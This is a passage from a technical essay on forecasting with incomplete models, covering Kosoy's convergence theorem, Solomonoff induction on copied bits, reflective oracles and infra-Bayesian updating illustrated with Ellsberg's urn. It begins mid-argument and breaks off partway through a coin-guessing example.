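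Kosoy therefore rescales the metric after each observation. After *n* observations, sequences that first differ at position *m* are at distance $2^{n-m}$, so the next bit always counts fully, the one after it counts half as much, and so on. Suppose the forecaster has just seen the first bit of a pair, gives the second bit a 70% chance of matching, and expects perfect copying from then on. Its distance from the copying model is 0.2 (two thirds of the 30% chance of a mismatch), however many bits came before.

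With these definitions, the main theorem is as follows. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a countable family of incomplete models, and let $M_n$ be the updated version of the model *M* after *n* observations. Then there is a forecaster *F* such that, for every *M* in $\mathcal{H}$, every distribution μ in *M*, and almost every sequence *x* under μ,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} d_n\big(F_n(x_{:n}),\,M_n(x_{:n})\big)=0,$$

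where $x_{:n}$ stands for the first *n* observations, $d_n$ for the rescaled metric, and the distance from a forecast to a set is its distance to the nearest members. In words, one forecaster converges with probability 1 to every model in the family that the true environment satisfies.

For the copied bits, this means that the probability of a match tends to 1 for the next pair, and also for the tenth or the thousandth pair from now. But the probability that the copying never fails need not tend to 1. For example, a forecaster could, after *n* observations, assign each future pair an independent 1/*n* chance of a mismatch. Its distance from the copying model would tend to zero, but on every day it would still assign probability 1 to a mismatch happening eventually.

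Bayesian inference does better when the true distribution is in the family. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that its forecasts then converge in *total variation*, which means they become accurate for all future events at once, including the event that the copying never fails. Kosoy left open whether some forecaster can achieve this for incomplete models.

### How the proof works

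Kosoy's proof assigns each model gamblers who would get rich if the forecasts stayed away from that model. A gambler chooses a payoff and pays the forecaster the payoff's expected value under the current forecast, so the bet is fair if the forecast is right.

In another of Kosoy's examples, a sensor reports 0, 1 or 2, and the model contains every distribution in which each reading always has a probability of at least 0.1. This covers any process observed through a sensor that has a 30% chance of giving a random reading. If the forecast for a 0 is 5%, a gambler can pay 5 cents for a share that is worth a dollar if the next reading is 0. The share's expected value is at least 10 cents under every distribution in the model, so the gambler can expect a profit without knowing which distribution is true.

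The Hahn–Banach theorem guarantees that such a bet exists whenever the forecast is some distance away from the model. Because the model is convex, a flat surface can separate it from the forecast, and this surface defines the bet. Without convexity, there might be no suitable bet. For example, if the model contained only "the next bit is certainly 0" and "the next bit is certainly 1", and the forecast were 50%, any bet on that bit that gained in one case would lose in the other.

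Each gambler has a tolerance ε and bets nothing while the forecast is within ε of the model. At a larger distance *r*, the size of the bet is at most *r* − ε, and its expected profit is at least $\tfrac12 r(r-\varepsilon)$ under every member of the model. Because the bet shrinks smoothly to zero as *r* approaches ε, it depends continuously on the forecast.

Like the market maker in logical induction, the forecaster then pools all the bets and looks for a forecast at which the pool cannot gain. Any distribution that puts all its weight on the sequences where the pooled bet pays most will work, because the bet's price then equals its highest possible payoff and the pool cannot profit on any sequence. The payoff depends on the forecast, so finding such a distribution is a fixed-point problem. The Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan theorem, a relative of Brouwer's theorem that also works in infinite dimensions,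 guarantees a solution.

A toy example with two gamblers shows how the pool learns. They bet on whether the second bit of each pair will match the first. The first gambler believes the second bit is always a copy, and the second believes it is a coin toss. At a price of *p* dollars for a match, the first demands 1 − *p* shares and the second demands 0.5 − *p*. If they have equal weight, their demands cancel at 75 cents. Each match then earns the first gambler 6.25 cents at the second's expense. If the second gambler has a budget of one dollar, it runs out after 16 matches, and the price of a match rises to one dollar.

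The full construction pools weighted copies of each gambler, each with a limited budget, like the trading firm in logical induction. Kosoy gives the copy of gambler number *k* with budget *b* the weight $1/\big((k+1)^2b^3\big)$, so all the copies together can lose at most $\pi^4/36$, or about 2.7. Since the pool never makes a profit, this bound also limits the gains of every gambler whose losses stay bounded, although the limit can be very large. For example, the copy of gambler number 9 with a budget of 10 has a weight of 1/100,000, so that gambler could gain up to about 270,000.

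With the copied bits, buying a match for less than a dollar guarantees a profit, so a limit on gains forces the mispricing to die out. This is less obvious with the noisy sensor, because a reading of 0 may come up only one time in ten, and a gambler who bets on it could have a long run of bad luck.

Kosoy deals with bad luck using the theory of martingales, which are mathematical models of fair games. A bet's stake is the difference between its best and worst outcomes. The expected profit of each bet is at least a fixed fraction α of its stake. If no stake is larger than 1, then by the time the stakes add up to *k*, the gambler has made at least $\alpha k-k^{3/4}$, except with probability at most $e^{-\sqrt{k}/18}$. For example, with α = 1/5 and *k* = 10,000, the profit is at least 1,000 with probability more than 99.6%.

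These probabilities of failure have a finite sum over all *k*, so with probability 1 only finitely many failures occur. The gambler's losses therefore stay bounded, and its profit would grow without bound if its stakes had an infinite total. The forecaster allows only a bounded profit, so the total of the stakes must be finite and the bets must shrink to zero. That happens only if the distance between the forecast and the model falls to ε or below in the limit. Each model has gamblers with tolerances ε of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the distance tends to zero.

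Bets on distant observations take a long time to settle. A gambler who kept adding new ones could risk unlimited losses, so each gambler waits until its earlier bets are nearly settled before placing more.

### Several true models at once

Only one complete hypothesis can be the true distribution, but an environment can satisfy many incomplete models, and the forecaster has to converge to every model it satisfies. This offers a way to avoid inertia, where a very wide credal set fails to narrow as evidence comes in.

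If each digit in a random stream has a 10% chance of being a 7, an incomplete model might specify only that this chance is fixed and unknown. Making the model convex requires including every mixture of the possible chances. After a million digits, the updated set still contains distributions under which later digits are nearly always 7, and others under which they almost never are. So a forecaster could converge to this model without ever learning the frequency.

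We can now add, for every pair of fractions *a* and *b*, a model in which the chance of a 7, given the past, always lies between *a* and *b*. There are only countably many such models. The stream satisfies the models for 9% to 11%, 9.9% to 10.1%, and so on. The forecaster converges to every model that the stream satisfies, so its probability for a 7 tends to 10%. This doesn't require any single model's interval to narrow, or anyone to choose a number of imaginary draws, such as two or twenty.

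If we want to predict only the next observation, the copying model is what researchers in online learning call a "sleeping expert", which makes predictions on some occasions and not on others. Incomplete models can also predict only part of an observation. Kosoy gives the example of a stream of numbers from 0 to 3 and a model that predicts that the next number will be odd, but not whether it will be 1 or 3.

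Some of this carries over to mathematics. A stream could list the truth value of an arithmetical sentence, then that of its double negation, then do the same for another sentence. The free bits may follow no computable rule, but the stream satisfies the copying model exactly, so the theorem applies.

The theorem does not apply in the same way to the digits of π. A calculation determines them, so the true distribution gives one sequence probability 1 and does not satisfy a model in which each digit has a 10% chance of being a 7. The theorem holds for almost every random sequence, but it does not rule out π being an exception. The corresponding result for logical inductors covers individual sequences in which no efficient method can find a pattern.

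### A sharp forecast and no rule for action

Only the hypotheses are sets of distributions. The forecast is always a single distribution, with a sharp probability for every event. The copying model allows any probability from 0 to 1 for the first bit of the next pair, and a reasoner with a credal set could report that whole range. Kosoy's forecaster has to give a single number, and unless some other true model constrains it, that number depends on which gamblers are on the list and how much weight each has. Early prices in logical induction are arbitrary for the same reason.

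The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so we cannot tell how many pairs the forecaster must see before it becomes, say, 99% sure of a match. It doesn't provide an algorithm either. Logical inductors are computable, though slow, whereas Kosoy deliberately leaves computational complexity out of the analysis. A later informal note, *On the computational feasibility of forecasting using gamblers*, suggests without proof that gamblers for incomplete models may be easier to handle than gamblers in general.

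Finally, the theorem covers only a forecaster that observes without acting. *Towards learning incomplete models using inner prediction* proposed that an agent choose its actions by ordinary expected utility, using the market's forecast as its probabilities. But an agent does not see what would have followed from the actions it did not take, so it has to explore. To find the best long-term plan, it might have to explore for as long as the plan would last. The outline suggests that weaker guarantees might be possible with less exploration.

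Acting on the arbitrary numbers can also harm an agent. Suppose that before each pair the agent may pay 50 cents for a share that is worth a dollar if the first bit is a 1, or 50 cents for a share that is worth a dollar if it is a 0. If its forecast for a 1 is 51%, it buys the share in a 1. An adversary who knows the forecast then makes the bit a 0, and makes it a 1 whenever the forecast is below 50%. The stream still satisfies the copying model, and the forecasts still converge to it, but the agent loses 50 cents every time it buys.

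An agent that applied maximin to the copying model would turn down both shares, because each has a lower expectation of minus 50 cents after subtracting its cost. It would still pay 90 cents for a share in a match. In the 2019 discussion, Kosoy wrote that she was unsure how significant the forecasting method was, since maximin is more natural for agents that learn from rewards. She thought the method might still be important somehow.

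## Whether one sharp probability distribution can learn partial regularities

Kosoy's case for incomplete models starts from a weakness of ordinary Bayesian learning. If every hypothesis describes the environment completely and none is true, a Bayesian seems unable to learn a rule that covers only part of the data. *A simple explanation of incomplete models* illustrates this worry with a stage magician who may be switching trick coins between tosses. We can test the worry on Solomonoff induction, which uses a single prior over complete hypotheses, including every computable one.

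### A guarantee that needs no true hypothesis

Solomonoff's method gives each hypothesis $\mu_i$ a weight $w_i=2^{-k}$, where *k* is the length in bits of its shortest description, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. The probability of a string *x* of observations is then the weighted sum

$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x),$$

and the forecast that the next bit will be a 1 is $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$.

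The usual convergence proof assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, but another guarantee holds on every sequence, even if none is. Define a forecaster's loss at each step as $-\log_2 p$ bits, where *p* is the probability it gave to what happened. The loss is one bit if *p* was 50% and two bits if it was 25%. The sum ξ(*x*) is at least as large as any one of its terms, and from this Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, derives that the mixture's total loss never exceeds that of hypothesis *i* by more than $-\log_2 w_i$ bits. If a hypothesis takes 20 bits to describe, the mixture's total loss is at most 20 bits greater than the hypothesis's, however long the sequence.

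This almost settles the copied-bits example, in which the second bit of each pair repeats the first and the first can be anything. Under one computable hypothesis, the first bit is a fair coin toss and the second is a copy. Over 1,000 pairs, this hypothesis loses 1,000 bits, all from predicting the first bit of each pair. If the hypothesis takes 20 bits to describe, the mixture loses at most 1,020. But that limit applies only to the total, so if the mixture predicted the first bits well and lost only 700 bits on them, it could lose 320 on the copies.

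A better rival would forecast the free bits exactly as the mixture does and always predict that the second bit is a copy. The losses on the free bits would then cancel, and the limit would apply to the copies alone. But this rival needs the mixture's forecasts, which no program can compute. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that for any computable forecaster, another program can run the forecaster and always output a bit to which it assigned a probability of at most 50%. The resulting sequence is computable, but the forecaster never learns it, so a forecaster that learns every computable sequence cannot be computable.

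### How the ordinary mixture fails on copied bits

No algorithm can separate the programs that produce output forever from those that eventually get stuck, so Solomonoff's usual mixture, **M**, includes both kinds. A stuck program gives no probability to either continuation, so **M**'s probabilities for 0 and 1 as the next bit add up to less than one.

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, used this missing probability to construct a copied-bits sequence that **M** never fully learns. They choose the free bits by watching **M**'s own probabilities:

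1. Pick a number *n* and start with an empty string.
2. Run better and better approximations of **M** from below. Whenever the probability of a string that is one bit longer rises above $2^{-n}$, append the other bit instead.
3. This can happen only finitely often, because each step uses up at least $2^{-n}$ of probability. It ends at some string *z*, both of whose continuations have probability at most $2^{-n}$.

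The string *z* itself is far more probable. A short program that contains the number *n* can carry out the same steps, print *z* and then get stuck, so *z* has a probability of at least some constant times $1/n^2$. For *n* = 100, this bound is a constant times $10^{-4}$, while each continuation has a probability below $10^{-30}$. So after *z*, nearly all of **M**'s weight is on stuck programs.

Lattimore and colleagues join such strings into an infinite sequence and then write every bit twice. At infinitely many pairs, a fixed share of **M**'s weight belongs to programs that output the first bit of the pair and then nothing more. At those pairs, **M**'s probability for a match is therefore below 1 by at least a fixed amount, even though every pair matches.

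The lost probability goes to neither value of the next bit, however. Solomonoff had proposed normalizing **M** by dividing the two values' probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one. Lattimore and colleagues prove that this normalized version learns the copying. Their theorem covers any computable rule that, after each history, either predicts the next bit or abstains. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions on a sequence, all correct, the normalized probability of the bit it predicts tends to 1. The other bits can arise in any way. For example, the sequence could alternate between images of handwritten characters, chosen in no computable way, and their correct labels.

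The proof concerns programs that break the rule. Cutting off such a program's output at its first violation turns the program into a description of a single finite string. Along every infinite sequence, the weight of such descriptions becomes negligible compared with the weight **M** gives to the string as the beginning of a longer one.

The theorem shows that one prior over complete hypotheses can learn a partial rule even when none of the hypotheses is true, which refutes the strongest version of the worry. But it gives no rate of learning and covers only rules that are never wrong. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether it extends to rules that give probabilities.

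### Missing probability as a credal set

Normalizing is only one way to treat the missing probability. Suppose **M** assigns probability 0.60 to a match and 0.01 to a mismatch, leaving 0.39 unassigned. The normalized forecast for a match is 0.60/0.61, or about 98%. Some theorists instead interpret the 0.39 as the chance that the sequence ends here.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the missing probability can just as naturally be read as total ignorance. The mixture then represents a credal set, which contains every distribution that divides the missing probability among the possible continuations. In the example, the probability of a match ranges from 0.60 to 0.99. On the sequence that Lattimore and colleagues constructed, the probability of a mismatch tends to 0, so the upper end of the interval tends to 1, but the lower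 end does not.

Wyeth and Hutter studied this reading for agents that choose actions. They calculate the value of a plan with the Choquet integral, a generalization of expected value to non-additive probabilities, which here equals the lower expectation, or worst case, over the credal set. When rewards are never negative and can be zero, the result is the standard value for such agents, because in the worst case all the missing probability goes to futures with no further reward. They add that reading the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism about it, and that a well-motivated normalization might be better.

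### Reflective oracles

To isolate the loss on the copied bits, we needed a hypothesis that uses the mixture's own forecasts. Solomonoff induction faces the same obstacle. As jessicata noted in *Forum Digest* (2015), it is meant for computable environments, which causes trouble when the environment contains a Solomonoff inductor.

An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program ever halts. Adding an ordinary oracle does not help, because a program with the oracle still cannot compute the mixture over all hypotheses that use it. With a stronger oracle, the same problem recurs for the hypotheses that use that oracle.

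Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proposed a different kind in 2015, the *reflective oracle*. It answers questions of the form "after this history, does program *T* output 1 with probability greater than *p*?" The program *T* may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

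The random answers prevent contradictions. A program can ask the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be false. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random. Every reflective oracle must answer this question with a fair coin, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024). For a similar reason, a logical inductor's prices tend to 50 cents on sentences about their own prices.

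A reflective oracle also fills in missing probability. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise never halts, the oracle answers as if the probability of a 1 were some fixed number between 0.5 and 0.8. Every program therefore yields a proper probability distribution. Another program can find any of these probabilities by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in, and 20 questions to the oracle are enough to locate it to within a millionth.

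Wyeth and colleagues use this to construct a Solomonoff-style forecaster, $\xi^O$, whose hypotheses are all the distributions that programs can produce with a reflective oracle *O*. As before, its loss exceeds that of each hypothesis by at most a constant, but $\xi^O$ is now itself one of the hypotheses. A program can read $\xi^O$'s forecasts, change some of them and leave the rest alone, and the result is also a hypothesis. In *Sleeping experts in the reflective Solomonoff prior*, Chiang and Wyeth use this to bound the forecaster's loss against experts that predict only some of the time.

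### A bound on the errors

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, extends the argument to rules that limit probabilities without fixing them. A rule consists of two computable functions, *l* and *u*, which give lower and upper bounds on the probability that the next bit is a 1 after each history σ. In the copied-bits example, the bounds are 0 and 1 for a free bit, and both equal the previous bit for a copy. Another rule might put the chance of a 1 between 30% and 70% at every step. The distributions that satisfy the bounds form a convex set, so each rule is an incomplete model.

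The rival hypothesis takes the forecast of $\xi^O$ and moves it to the nearest permitted value:

$$\nu(1\mid\sigma)=\max\{\,l(\sigma),\ \min\{\xi^O(1\mid\sigma),\,u(\sigma)\}\,\}.$$

Under the looser rule, a forecast of 20% becomes 30%, and a forecast of 50% doesn't change. Let *K* be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the two bounds. On every sequence, the total loss of $\xi^O$ exceeds the rival's by at most *K* + *C* bits, where the constant *C* depends only on the forecaster and how we encode programs.

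With the copied bits, the two forecasters agree on every free bit, and the rival loses nothing on the copies. So $\xi^O$ loses at most *K* + *C* bits in total on the copies, whoever chooses the free bits. Suppose *K* + *C* is 100. Each time $\xi^O$ gives a match a probability below 50%, it loses more than one bit, so this happens fewer than 100 times. Each time the probability is below 90%, it loses more than 0.152 bits, so this happens at most 657 times.

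For looser rules, a single outcome may favour the worse forecast, so the guarantee has to be an average. Suppose the forecast is 20% when the rule permits 30% to 70%. If the true chance is 30%, the rival's expected advantage on that bit is about 0.028, measured in natural logarithms, and if the true chance is 50%, it is about 0.136. In general, a forecast that lies a distance *d* outside the permitted interval costs at least $2d^2$ on average, under any distribution that respects the rule. The total cost is limited, which gives Kusum's main theorem:

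$$2\,E_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^2\Big]\ \le\ (K+C)\ln 2,$$

where μ is any distribution in the incomplete model and $d_t$ is the distance at step *t*.

If *K* + *C* is again 100 bits, the right-hand side is about 69.3. Each error larger than 0.1 uses up more than 0.02 of it, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 3,466. For errors larger than 0.01, the bound is about 350,000. With probability 1, the distance tends to zero.

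This result improves on Kosoy's convergence theorem, which gives no rate, although nobody has calculated *C* and 100 bits is only an illustration. It limits the number of large errors but not when they occur, so the last one could come very late. It also answers, for the reflective forecaster, the question about probabilistic rules that Lattimore and colleagues left open. The question remains open for the ordinary normalized mixture.

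Kusum's forecaster is also calibrated on every sequence. If it gives infinitely many forecasts well inside the range from 75% to 85%, and we give less weight to forecasts near the edges, the proportion of 1s after forecasts in that range ends up within the range or arbitrarily close to it. A logical inductor can fail to be calibrated in this way when the answers to many sentences arrive late and together. $\xi^O$ avoids this problem because it receives each bit before it forecasts the next.

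### What the sharp forecaster leaves out

So a reasoner does not have to give up using a single prior for forecasting because of non-realizability. Kusum's theorem uses the convex set as an assumption about the environment, and its forecaster, unlike Kosoy's, does not need to include that set among its hypotheses.

Kosoy's theorem still covers more kinds of rule than Kusum's. Kusum proves the result for binary sequences and rules that confine the next bit's probability to an interval. An extension covers the probability of one chosen event within the next *m* bits, with a bound on total squared error that grows roughly in proportion to *m*. A rule that makes 00 and 11 equally likely as the next two bits also defines a convex set, but it links two probabilities instead of confining one to an interval.

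The forecasts for the free bits also remain arbitrary, because they depend on the programming language that determines which hypotheses count as simple. Sterkenburg notes that changing the language can change the probability of a given sequence by any factor. With $\xi^O$, the forecasts also depend on the choice of oracle.

The greatest drawback is that a reflective oracle, unlike a logical inductor, cannot be computable, as Putnam's argument shows. The best available oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge to the right answers, without ever showing how close they are. Sterkenburg's objection to ordinary Solomonoff induction applies here too. Anyone who uses the approximations has to stop somewhere, and if a program decides when to stop, the forecasts are computable and therefore not universal.

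For the same reason, we can learn little from $\xi^O$ about uncertainty in mathematics. A short program computes the binary digits of π, so after seeing enough of them, $\xi^O$ predicts the rest almost perfectly, however long the calculation would take. It can be uncertain because it lacks information about its environment, but not because it lacks computing time.

### When an agent acts on the forecasts

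Kosoy's forecaster could lose money to an adversary who looked at its forecast for each free bit and bet on the less likely value. Against $\xi^O$, the outcome depends on the adversary. If the adversary is a program that consults the same oracle, its behaviour is one of $\xi^O$'s hypotheses, so the forecasts for the free bits must become accurate too. They can do so only by settling at exactly 50%, where the oracle's answers are random and the adversary's choices are in effect coin tosses. An agent that relied on these forecasts would then see no advantage in either bet.

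Game theorists call the general problem the *grain of truth* problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that Bayesian players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if each gives some positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. It was hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to construct one. Wyeth and colleagues completed the solution for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, where the players know the game and eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain much by changing strategy alone. Players who do not know the game can still converge by *Thompson sampling*, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and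 acting on it for a while. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives another construction, for agents whose prior covers universes that contain agents like themselves.

These results give guarantees about actions, but they get them by making the problem realizable again. Every opponent has to be in the class, and all players have to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find that assumption hard to justify for people, except perhaps for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

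An adversary outside the class can still profit from the agent's bets on the free bits. Kusum's theorem holds against such an adversary too, but it limits errors only on the copied bits.

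## Infra-Bayesian beliefs: worst cases and a consistent way to update

An adversary can profit from a forecaster just by choosing which bets to offer. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) illustrates this with a game about two unrelated yes-or-no questions. The answer to each is yes with probability 1/2. A predictor called Omega chooses one question to ask, and the player answers yes, answers no or refuses to bet. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega can predict both the true answers and how the player would respond to each question.

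Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, assumes that neither Omega's choice nor his own reply has any bearing on the true answer. Whichever question he hears, a bet looks worth 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 dollars, so he bets. But he would get both questions right only a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters, Omega asks a question that he gets wrong. His real expected payoff is

$$\tfrac14\times 1.10-\tfrac34\times 1=-0.475 \text{ dollars}.$$

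Becoming suspicious isn't enough to protect Bob. If he decides that Omega prefers questions whose answer is no, he will answer no, and Omega will foresee this and ask a question whose answer is yes. If he uses a single distribution in which his reply is irrelevant to the correct answer, then once he has heard the question, either yes or no has a probability of at least 1/2, so one of the two bets always looks worth at least 5 cents.

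Gelb's other player, Ingrid, uses a credal set. It contains every joint distribution of the true answers and Omega's choice that gives each of the four combinations of answers probability 1/4. In one member, Omega asks a question whose answer is no whenever at least one of the two answers is no, so a plan to answer yes to both questions has an expected value of −0.475 dollars. The set contains a similar member for every other plan to answer both. A plan to answer only one question has a slightly worse worst case, an average loss of 50 cents, because Omega can ask that question exactly when Ingrid would get it wrong. Refusing both is worth zero under every member, so it is the maximin choice.

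Bob can refuse too, if he drops the independence assumption and treats his own reply as evidence. He would then reason that Omega has probably asked him this question because he is about to get it wrong. If he gives each reply a 25% chance of being right, he expects to lose $0.475 on either bet. Gelb objects that this commits Bob to an odd causal structure, but Omega's selection of questions can produce the correlation without Bob's reply affecting the truth. A Bayesian can therefore refuse the bets if he has a fairly accurate idea of how Omega picks questions. Ingrid needs no such idea, which is an advantage when Omega is hard to model. Bob cannot model Omega perfectly if Omega models him perfectly, because his model would have to include a complete copy of himself.

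Ingrid's way of deciding is the starting point of *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of belief and action that Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in August 2020 under the forum names Vanessa and Diffractor. Kosoy's theorem on incomplete models covered only a forecaster that observes but doesn't act. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* aims for an agent that acts well in any environment with some easily computed regularities, however complex the rest of the environment is. Another motive was to handle Newcomb-like problems, in which the environment reacts to a prediction of the agent's choices. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that she had only vaguely heard of imprecise probability when the idea came to her, and that the main novelty was connecting it with the theory of agents that learn from rewards.

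Ingrid's refusal is the best plan only if Omega can foresee everything she does. With a coin that Omega cannot predict, she could answer at random, be right half the time whatever Omega asked, and earn 5 cents a round. Diffractor and Vanessa do not assume that their agents have such a coin. The agents follow deterministic plans, and any source of randomness is part of the environment, so it may be biased or someone else may be able to read it.

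### Why updating every member separately fails

Ingrid makes only one decision, but an agent that learns has to revise its beliefs. The obvious method is to condition every member of the credal set on the observation and then apply maximin to the result. Diffractor and Vanessa had meant to write a short summary of the older work on incomplete models, but they couldn't find a good update rule for sets of environments, and this led them to a more general kind of belief.

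Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow, shows the problem. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, study a two-stage version of his experiment. Somebody draws a marble and looks at it. If it is yellow, you win a dollar. If it isn't, they tell you so, and you bet on red or blue and win a dollar if you are right.

Before the draw, a plan to bet on blue is the same as a bet on "blue or yellow", which has a lower expectation of 2/3. A plan to bet on red is the same as a bet on "red or yellow", which has a lower expectation of 1/3, so under maximin you plan to bet on blue.

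Now you hear that the marble is not yellow. Write β for the share of blue marbles in the urn, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Conditioning gives

$$\Pr(\text{red}\mid\text{not yellow})=\frac{1/3}{1/3+\beta},$$

which ranges from 1/3, if all 60 unknown marbles are blue, to 1, if none are. The probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3. The bet on red now has a lower expectation of 1/3 and the bet on blue has a lower expectation of 0, so you switch to red, although you had planned for exactly this news.

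Memberwise updating lacks *dynamic consistency*, the property that a plan judged best in advance is still judged best after each observation. If you knew before the draw that you would switch, you would pay up to 33 cents to have somebody else place the bet on blue for you. The reversal doesn't require complete ignorance of the mixture. Hanany and Klibanoff get it with an urn in which one colour has probability 1/3 and each of the others has a probability between 1/4 and 5/12.

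The switch happens because the worst case changes. Before the draw, a shortage of blue marbles could not hurt the plan to bet on blue, because each missing blue marble meant one more yellow marble, which also wins. Memberwise updating discards the yellow marbles, so their wins no longer make up for a shortage of blue.

If yellow wins nothing, the best plan from the start is to bet on red, because its lower expectation is 1/3, while blue's is 0. After you hear "not yellow", both games have the same two colours left and the same two bets. Yet the best plan was blue in one game and red in the other. A rule that considers only the remaining possibilities must break one of the plans, or at best leave you indifferent in both games, as a belief of 50% in each colour would.

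Hanany and Klibanoff close that loophole by adding a third option, which in this urn could be a sure 60 cents in place of a bet. Before the draw, planning to take the 60 cents on "not yellow" has a lower expectation of 20 cents in the game where yellow wins nothing and 60 cents in the game where yellow wins a dollar, so the best plans do not change. To stick to those plans after learning "not yellow", you would have to value a bet on red at 60 cents or more in one game and a bet on blue at 60 cents or more in the other, and no single credal set gives both values.

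### Measures with a constant

Infra-Bayesianism solves the problem by attaching extra information to each member of the set. An *a-measure* is a pair (λμ, *b*), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor and *b* is a constant, neither of them negative. It gives a payoff *f* the value

$$\lambda E_\mu[f]+b.$$

Kosoy explained in the interview that the scale factor represents how probable the agent's current branch was initially, and the constant represents the expected payoff in the other branches. An ordinary probability distribution is an a-measure with λ = 1 and *b* = 0.

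An *infradistribution* is a set *H* of such objects, and its lower expectation is the smallest value that any of them gives:

$$\underline{E}_H(f)=\min_{(\lambda\mu,\,b)\in H}\big(\lambda E_\mu[f]+b\big).$$

All payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Like a credal set, an infradistribution must be closed and convex. It must also be normalized, so that a constant payoff of 0 has value 0 and a constant payoff of 1 has value 1. This corresponds to the rule that probabilities add up to 1.

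A further condition is that the set must already contain everything one could add without lowering any worst case. Two sets that give the same lower expectation to every payoff then become the same set, so no difference between two infradistributions is merely a matter of notation. To make this work, the theory allows some added elements to have negative weights, as long as their constants are large enough to make up for them. The elements that determine the worst cases are all ordinary a-measures. (There is also a technical condition that small changes in the payoff cause only small changes in its value.)

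We can also describe an infradistribution without sets, by the value it assigns to each payoff. Apart from normalization and continuity, two properties characterize these values. If one payoff is at least as good as another in every case, its value is at least as high, and a mixture of two payoffs is worth at least the average of their values. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, bets on blue and on yellow each have a lower expectation of 0, but a ticket that pays half a dollar on either colour has a lower expectation of 1/3. An ordinary probability distribution would make the ticket worth exactly the average of the two bets. Kosoy finds this description more elegant than the one with sets.

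The notation has changed since 2020, and Diffractor and Vanessa no longer recommend their own posts as an introduction. Gelb's newer sequence, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, starts with credal sets and later introduces "supracontributions", which generalize credal sets in a different way.

### The update rule

Suppose the agent observes an event *L*. Let *g* be the payoff that the agent would have received if *L* had not happened. The update first changes each a-measure as follows:

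$$(\lambda\mu,\ b)\ \mapsto\ \big(\lambda\mu_{L},\ \ b+\lambda E_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\big).$$

Here $\mu_L$ is the part of μ inside the event, before it is scaled up, and 1 − *L* equals 1 outside the event and 0 inside it. The update adds to the constant the expected payoff from the branches that the observation has ruled out.

The second step restores normalization by subtracting the same amount from every constant and multiplying everything by the same factor. If we write $f_Lg$ for the plan that pays *f* if the event happens and *g* if it doesn't, the two steps together give

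$$\underline{E}_{H\mid L,g}(f)=\frac{\underline{E}_H(f_Lg)-\underline{E}_H(0_Lg)}{\underline{E}_H(1_Lg)-\underline{E}_H(0_Lg)}.$$

Only the first term on the top line depends on *f*, so the agent ranks its options after the observation exactly as it ranked the complete plans before it. The update is therefore dynamically consistent.

In the urn where yellow wins a dollar, the member with a share β of blue marbles becomes an a-measure with weight 1/3 on red, weight β on blue, and a constant of 2/3 − β for the dollar that yellow would have won. A bet on blue is worth β + (2/3 − β) = 2/3 under every member. A bet on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − β) = 1 − β, which falls to 1/3 when all the unknown marbles are blue. Normalization doesn't change these values, so you keep to your plan.

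If yellow wins nothing, the constants are all zero. Before normalization, a bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on blue is worth 0 in the worst case. A sure dollar is also worth only 1/3, because an urn without blue marbles makes "not yellow" that improbable. Normalization therefore multiplies everything by 3. These are the worst-case values under the two ways of updating:

| If yellow pays | Plans before the draw | After "not yellow", every member updated | After "not yellow", infra-Bayesian update |
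|---|---|---|---|
| one dollar | red 1/3, blue 2/3 | red 1/3, blue 0 | red 1/3, blue 2/3 |
| nothing | red 1/3, blue 0 | red 1/3, blue 0 | red 1, blue 0 |

The rule also removes the practical problem with dilation. Without it, a maximin agent would pay not to look at the painted coin, because seeing either word would make it refuse a bet on heads that it had been willing to buy. Suppose the agent has 40 cents, which it can keep or spend on a share worth a dollar if the coin landed heads. Let *x* be a member's probability that the program's output is even. The agent sees "even", and it would also have bought the share after seeing "odd", so the member's constant is (1 − *x*)/2. Buying adds *x*/2, which brings the total to 50 cents under every member. Keeping the money adds 20 cents, and that total can be as low as 20 cents. The agent therefore buys the share and no longer has a reason to pay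 not to look.

That calculation used what the agent would have done after seeing the other word. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example in which this alone decides the best action. An agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments:

- In COPY, it earns 1 if it names the side that the coin shows, and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin shows tails. If the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

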